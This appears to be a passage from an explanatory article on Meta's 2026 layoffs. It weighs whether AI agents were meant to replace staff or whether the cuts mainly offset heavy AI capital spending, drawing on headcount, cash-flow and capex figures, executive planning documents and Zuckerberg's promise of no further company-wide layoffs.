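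A court could begin by comparing layoff rates. If Meta laid off 10% of comparable employees and 500 people were on medical leave, an unbiased process would lay off about 50 of them. Chance could easily explain 60 layoffs, but not 100. Even 100 wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because managers can also be biased against people who are away, so the employees would need records of how Meta drew up its layoff lists. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the employees won, that would show a serious fault in how Meta chose whom to lay off, but very little about whether it expected agents to do their jobs.

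### Were the cuts really about the cost of AI?

Meta gave a reason for the layoffs that didn't depend on agents doing employees' work. In her April memo, Gale wrote that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making", and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors much the same that month. The largest of these investments was in data centers and chips. In January, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. By October it expected $135 billion to $145 billion, almost double what it spent in 2025.

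The company's quarterly results show its staff shrinking as this spending grew:

| Quarter ending | Employees | Capital spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | $19.8 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472, including about 8,000 already laid off | $31.1 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | 66,775 | $34.9 billion |

Meta would have to spend another $49 billion in the last three months of the year to reach even the bottom of its October forecast.

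The layoffs can pay for only a tiny part of Meta's capital spending. If each of the 8,000 people laid off cost Meta $400,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the company saves $3.2 billion a year, enough to cover about eight days of that spending. Adding the 6,000 roles that Meta left unfilled brings the saving to $5.6 billion, or 4% of annual capital spending. The midpoint of Meta's spending forecast rose by $15 billion between January and October, nearly three times the combined saving.

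But the saving is much larger relative to Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, which was only $784 million in the second quarter. Saving $3.2 billion a year, or $800 million a quarter, would have roughly doubled that figure if Meta paid those employees entirely in cash. In practice, it would have saved less at first, because of severance pay and because technology companies pay employees partly in shares.

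Meta had a reason to save money, though only because it had decided to spend so much on AI. Gergely doubts that it had any financial need to rush, because its revenue and profits were at record levels, but a very profitable company can still run short of cash. When Meta builds a data center, it pays the builders and chip suppliers now but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates its profit. Meta (2026) reported $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June. In the third quarter its free cash flow was negative, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, Gerut reports. In October Meta announced a plan for a new class of non-voting stock, which would raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

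Cost probably explains more of the May layoffs than of Project OT as a whole. If saving money had been the only aim, Meta would not have needed a theory about agents or a new design for its teams. It would also have had more reason to lay people off in November than in May, because by the autumn it was spending more, had less cash coming in and faced large legal bills. Yet it did not revive the second wave of layoffs, so something other than cost must have counted against doing so.

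The two explanations can also support each other. A company short of cash has a strong motive to believe that software can do its employees' work, and may act on that belief before it has good evidence. People can lose their jobs because AI is expensive, even if no agent can replace them.

### Did the promise of no more layoffs hold?

After the layoffs, Zuckerberg told the remaining staff that he did not expect any more company-wide layoffs in 2026. In June he said, "I don't want to over promise," explaining that the world was changing in ways Meta couldn't control. He added that the company would almost certainly make more mistakes as it adapted to AI.

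The promise appears to have held so far. November passed without the second wave, and Meta does not appear to have announced any other company-wide cut by early December. The headcount figures are also consistent with the promise. Excluding the 8,000 people who were already leaving, Meta had about 67,500 employees at the end of June, and it reported 66,775 three months later. Ordinary resignations could easily explain that fall of about 1%, but so could small cuts to individual teams.

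Meta's workforce fell by about 12,000 between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026, and the May layoffs account for only two-thirds of that. The other 4,000 or so left in other ways, and Meta did not replace them. Some probably resigned because of the reorganization, but Project OT also included ways to shrink the workforce without announcing more layoffs, such as closing open positions and pushing out people whom Meta rated as poor performers.

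Zuckerberg's promise never covered cuts to individual teams. Reality Labs, for example, might face cuts because Meta plans to move investment from it to AI. He does not appear to have extended the promise beyond December.

Either of two legal bills would give Meta a reason to cut costs, so new layoffs in 2027 would not necessarily mean that agents had become good enough to replace people. Meta has agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over the next decade to settle claims about harm to teenagers, although the exact amount depends partly on other companies. On 21 October a New Mexico judge also ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal that order.

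### Which evidence points which way

The tools themselves are the best evidence that Meta meant its agents to help people. Second Brain finds documents for employees, and an employee built it without any apparent instruction to save jobs or cut them. Zuckerberg told investors in January that Meta was investing in AI tools so that individuals could "get more done", and The Star quotes him as adding that he thought work would be "a lot more fun." But he said this in the same month as the Hawaii retreat, so his public optimism is weak evidence of what he was planning in private. Meta has more recently advertised that it is "betting on people", but this is even weaker evidence because it followed months of bad publicity about the layoffs.

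Meta's actions since May count for more. It has not resumed the cuts, even though its agents have improved and its cash has run down. But only seven months have passed, and for all of that time Zuckerberg was bound by a promise he had made to a very unhappy workforce.

The planning documents are the strongest evidence for replacement. Executives wrote them for each other, not to reassure employees or impress investors, and they describe AI taking over daily work while fewer people supervise it. The 60% scenarios make sense only if somebody or something else does most of the missing people's work. Bosworth's vision of a company where agents "primarily do the work" is consistent with this. But the documents cover only some teams, and outsiders have seen only the parts that Reuters chose to quote.

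Several of the facts that most angered employees fit both explanations. Meta would have needed to record people's keystrokes whether the agents were meant to help them or replace them. It could have moved 7,000 people to AI training because it valued them or because it thought their old teams could manage without them. In his August essay, Zuckerberg predicts plenty of jobs overall but concedes that "company sizes may shrink".

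Meta's leaders probably wanted agents to help the employees they kept and hoped that this would let them keep fewer. For a few months in 2026 they seriously planned for much smaller teams, so employees' fears had some basis.

But the May layoffs are poor evidence that agents had replaced anyone. Meta's data at the time suggested that agents were not delivering the gains the company had hoped for, so they can't have been doing the work of 8,000 people. Presumably some of that work stopped and the remaining employees took on the rest.
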